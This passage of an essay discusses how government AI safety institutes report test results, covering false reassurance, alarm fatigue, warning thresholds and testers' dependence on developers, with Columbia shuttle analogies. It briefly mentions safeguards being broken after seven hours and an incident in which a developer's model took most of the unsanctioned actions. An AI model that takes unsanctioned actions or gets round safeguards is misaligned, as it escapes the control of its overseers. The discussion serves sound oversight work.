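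AI evaluations are unlikely to damage a model in this way, but they can have the same effect on confidence. In its December 2025 announcement, the UK government reported "huge strides" in safeguards and a 40-fold improvement. It also admitted that every system remained vulnerable and that the findings were not an assessment of real-world risk. A busy reader will probably remember the improvement rather than these caveats. *Self evaluation tool*, a guide by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers to lessons from *Columbia*, warns that because disasters are so rare, a false sense of security can easily make people less diligent.

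Without government results, however, people would hear mostly from the developers, and they would be no more anxious or attentive. The better remedy is to state failures as prominently as improvements and to say which dangers nobody tested. "The safeguards took seven hours to break instead of ten minutes" is less comforting than "a 40-fold improvement", and it gives readers more information. The objection is strongest when people are told only that a government has tested a model. Many will take that as approval, although neither institute approves models.

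The opposite worry is that a steady supply of alarming results will dull people's attention. There appears to be no direct research on whether people get used to reports about AI risk, so the argument rests on comparison with other cases. The shuttle is again a fairly good analogy. *System Effects* concludes that neither O-ring erosion nor foam debris looked like a signal of danger at the time, because anomalies were normal. But the shuttle engineers were handling a physical fault, and newspaper readers or ministers may behave differently.

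A controlled study would be cheap, and the institutes could use old data. Researchers could randomly split several hundred officials into three groups and show them all the same five results. The first group would see each model beside its predecessor, the second would see the whole series, and the third would see the series with a limit fixed beforehand. The researchers would then ask each group which results called for action. The institutes would learn whether their preferred charts work.

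An institute can limit how often it issues warnings. If it issues one whenever a model sets a record, it may do so every few weeks. If it instead issues one each time the cyber time horizon grows tenfold, it would do so about every 16 months, at the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. It could still publish the ordinary scores on schedule. Something dangerous might happen between warnings, so the institute would need an exception for new kinds of results, such as an attack on a real person.

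The most difficult objection is that testers may depend on the organisations they test. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle's safety staff got most of their funding from the shuttle programme, which weakened them as independent advisers. They were mostly silent during *Columbia*'s last mission. The UK institute relies on developers for early access to models, though not for its budget, and it may be tempted to soften its wording to keep that access.

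The institute's account of the July incident named Anthropic's model as responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions, and there is little sign that the institute softened it. A month later, Anthropic left the institute out of testing Mythos 5.1. Nobody has shown that the two events are connected, and there are other possible explanations. But an official drafting the next report would almost certainly have the exclusion in mind.

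A legal right to test models would remove most of this pressure. Without one, the institute could at least define its terms before it knows whose model they will describe. It might decide that "can reliably complete" means success in at least eight attempts out of ten, and "sometimes completes" means one to seven. A developer could still complain about the result, but the institute would have much less room to soften its wording.
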